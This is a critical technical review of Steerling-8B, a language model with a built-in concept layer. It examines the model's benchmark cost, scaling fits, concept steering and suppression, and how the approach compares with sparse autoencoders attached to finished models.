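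Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting the named concepts in new text. This is good evidence that the module learned to predict its labels. Madsen and colleagues report a concept loss of 0.002, which is much weaker evidence because a model could get nearly the same loss while ignoring the text. Atlas assigns about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a typical chunk, so a model that gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022.

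Madsen and colleagues checked the concept vectors by having Mistral rate how well each sampled concept's name matched the tokens its vector promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, and 3.81 after instruction tuning. A 4 means the tokens mostly represent the concept, and a 3 means many are off-topic.

### What the concept module costs

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Pretraining on the first 1.2 trillion took about three weeks on 320 A100 processors. The table compares its average benchmark scores with those of other models of similar size. The averages cover seven tests for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned ones, so scores can't be compared across columns.

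| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the other models on average, and those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The six other base models average 57.8, so the 10% figure is roughly right, but the best of them scores almost 16 points higher than Steerling-8B.

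Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends on one test, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Steerling-8B scored 44.4, compared with 13.1 for LLaMA2 and 17.4 for DeepSeek. Without that test, both older models would be slightly ahead. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B is 21 points behind LLaDA, another diffusion model of the same size.

These comparisons can't show how much the concept module itself lowers performance, because the models also differ in their data, compute and training methods. Ismail and colleagues earlier compared otherwise identical models with and without the module, using next-token and diffusion models at three sizes each. The accuracy curves on five benchmarks almost overlapped, and the researchers called the small gap a "fixed tax". A gap this small is surprising if those models used the design without a residual, which was later found to reduce performance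 so much.

Madsen and colleagues repeated the comparison with more sizes, from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For several computing budgets *C*, they estimated the lowest loss a model of any size could reach, then fitted a power law:

$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

For next-token models, *α* was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it; for diffusion models, it was −0.053 and −0.072. A more negative exponent means the loss falls faster as compute increases, so these runs give no sign that the penalty grows with scale. Madsen and colleagues think the difference arises because the full list of concepts is too large for the smallest models. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but 4% in Steerling-8B.

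The researchers say the module worsens performance by a small, fixed offset, but this offset is in the exponents, so it doesn't tell us how much worse a particular model is. Their experiments also cover less than the three orders of magnitude they claim. The largest compute budget was about 17 times the smallest for models without the module, and 31 times for models with it. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, and the researchers compared it only with a prediction from the smaller models that had the module. The predicted loss was 2.61, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. Training an 8-billion-parameter model without the module on the same data would measure the module's effect directly, but it would be expensive.

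### Steering the text

If the concepts govern the output, changing one should change the text. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the prompt "Things to know before you start", which normally leads to instructions for installing games on a Mac. Steering is meant to redirect the same prompt towards a chosen concept, such as landlord and tenant law.

The method doesn't overwrite a concept's activation in the module. It adds the concept's vector, rescaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength *γ*, to the hidden states in several earlier layers, at every position that is still masked:

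$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\,\frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c\rVert}$$

Researchers steer ordinary language models in the same way, but they have to estimate the vector from the trained model's activations. In Steerling-8B, the vector is already one of the model's parameters.

Madsen and colleagues tested 72 random concepts. Mistral scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two scores.

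| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model made its text express the concept more strongly than describing the concept in the prompt did, but the text was worse. Roughly a third of the concepts, apparently rarer ones, never became active in the module however strongly the researchers injected them. At this stage, the concept module supplied about 85% of the contribution to each token, so a large contribution from the module doesn't guarantee control over the concepts.

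The further training included four short steering phases, in which the researchers injected concept vectors at tokens that expressed the concept and rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing words typical of it. Benchmark scores hardly changed. In a shorter trial, adding the steering phases to the same training raised the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244 and the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139, so their main benefit was better text.

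Even then, the harmonic mean was no higher than the pretrained model had achieved with the prompt alone. As with Laguna and colleagues' fine-tuning, the steering phases may also have trained the model to produce a special response to edits that it does not use in its ordinary predictions.

Nguyen tested the released model on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen reported no comparison with prompting, although the post criticises prompting as unreliable.

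Removing a concept is also harder than the exact sum suggests. Subtracting its contribution lowers the tokens that the concept favours, but it raises those whose weights point the other way. For the concept "academic and commercial publishing", this promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore lower only the favoured tokens. If *ℓ<sub>v</sub>* is the score of token *v*, *e<sub>c</sub>* the concept's rescaled vector and *s* the strength of the suppression, the new score is

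$$\ell_v - s\,\max(0,\; W_v^\top e_c)$$

They also push the hidden states away from the concept. This may suppress the topic effectively, but it is not the same as deleting one term of the sum.

### The case against explaining finished models

Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training does nothing to make a network organise its activations into parts people can name. A method that looks for such parts after training, such as a probe, may find something the network doesn't use. An autoencoder's features also vary between training runs. Madsen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on tests of probing and editing.

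Their deeper objection is that equally accurate networks can work in different ways, so even a correct explanation may describe something peculiar to one training run. They fix the list of concepts before training so that every run must be explained in the same terms.

This seems only partly successful. A fixed list determines which names can appear in an explanation, but two runs could still give "tenancy law" different roles. The unknown concepts aren't fixed in advance, so someone has to interpret and name them after training, as with an autoencoder's features.

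Training on concept labels also creates a risk that the module predicts the labels accurately while the information that determines the output passes through the unknown concepts or the residual. Madsen and colleagues reply that the known concepts are part of the sum from which the output layer computes its scores, and that their losses discourage the model from relying on the residual. This is an advantage over a probe, but it doesn't show that the known concepts account for most of the output. Showing that would require measuring their share separately from that of the unknown concepts.

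A concept can also encode information that its name doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The module would still report the concept's exact effect on the output, but the name would be incomplete. To guard against this, they rely on the concept loss, the use of labelled concepts during training and the ratings of the concept vectors.

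None of those safeguards measures how much a concept's activation reveals beyond its label. Neither does the penalty on correlation between known and unknown concepts, which worsened from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning. One could test the finished model by replacing its predicted concepts with the Atlas labels, holding everything else fixed, and measuring how much worse it becomes at filling in masked tokens. A large drop could indicate leakage, but it could also mean the labels are wrong.

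### Attaching the layer to a finished language model

A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a few active features, can split a finished model's hidden state in almost the same way. If feature *j* has activation *a<sub>j</sub>* and direction *d<sub>j</sub>*, then

$$h = \sum_j a_j d_j + b + e$$

where *b* is a constant and *e* is the reconstruction error. Applied to the last hidden state before a linear output layer, this also divides every token's score into exact contributions. Exact arithmetic is therefore not an advantage of training concepts in. The advantage would have to come from a smaller residual, better names or more reliable control.

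Keeping the error term leaves the language model's output unchanged, but the error then acts as an unnamed residual. Dropping it gives the rest of the network only an approximation of the original activations, which usually reduces performance. De Santis and colleagues' ImageNet classifier kept about 97% of its accuracy when the error term was dropped. Language models may be more sensitive, because they choose among many similar tokens and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that reconstruction improves predictably as autoencoders grow, so a larger autoencoder can recover some of the loss.

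CB-SAE combines an autoencoder's discovered features with predefined concepts, which brings this approach closer to Steerling-8B's division of concepts into known and unknown. The predefined concepts depend on the quality of their labels, as in any other conversion.

Attaching a concept layer to a pretrained model avoids the largest expense of training one in. Guide Labs had to annotate its entire training corpus and then use about 161,000 GPU-hours for pretraining. Adding named concepts later with the same method would require annotating the text again and more training. Developers can also attach a layer to the best model available. Even if the layer lowered OLMo 2's score on the base-model benchmarks by ten points, OLMo 2 would still score higher than Steerling-8B.

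Attached autoencoders have a poor record in steering, however. AxBench, the benchmark from which Madsen and colleagues took their test procedure, found that even simple baselines steer better than sparse autoencoders. But in their steering tests, Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B only with prompting and with no steering, so it remains unclear whether its built-in vectors work better than vectors estimated from a similar model after training.

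Guide Labs could test this with the models from its scaling runs, which include ordinary diffusion models and versions with the concept module, trained on the same data. It could attach an autoencoder to one of the ordinary models, then steer that model and the version with the concept module towards the same concepts. This would be a far more direct comparison of attached and trained-in concept layers than comparing Steerling-8B with other companies' models.
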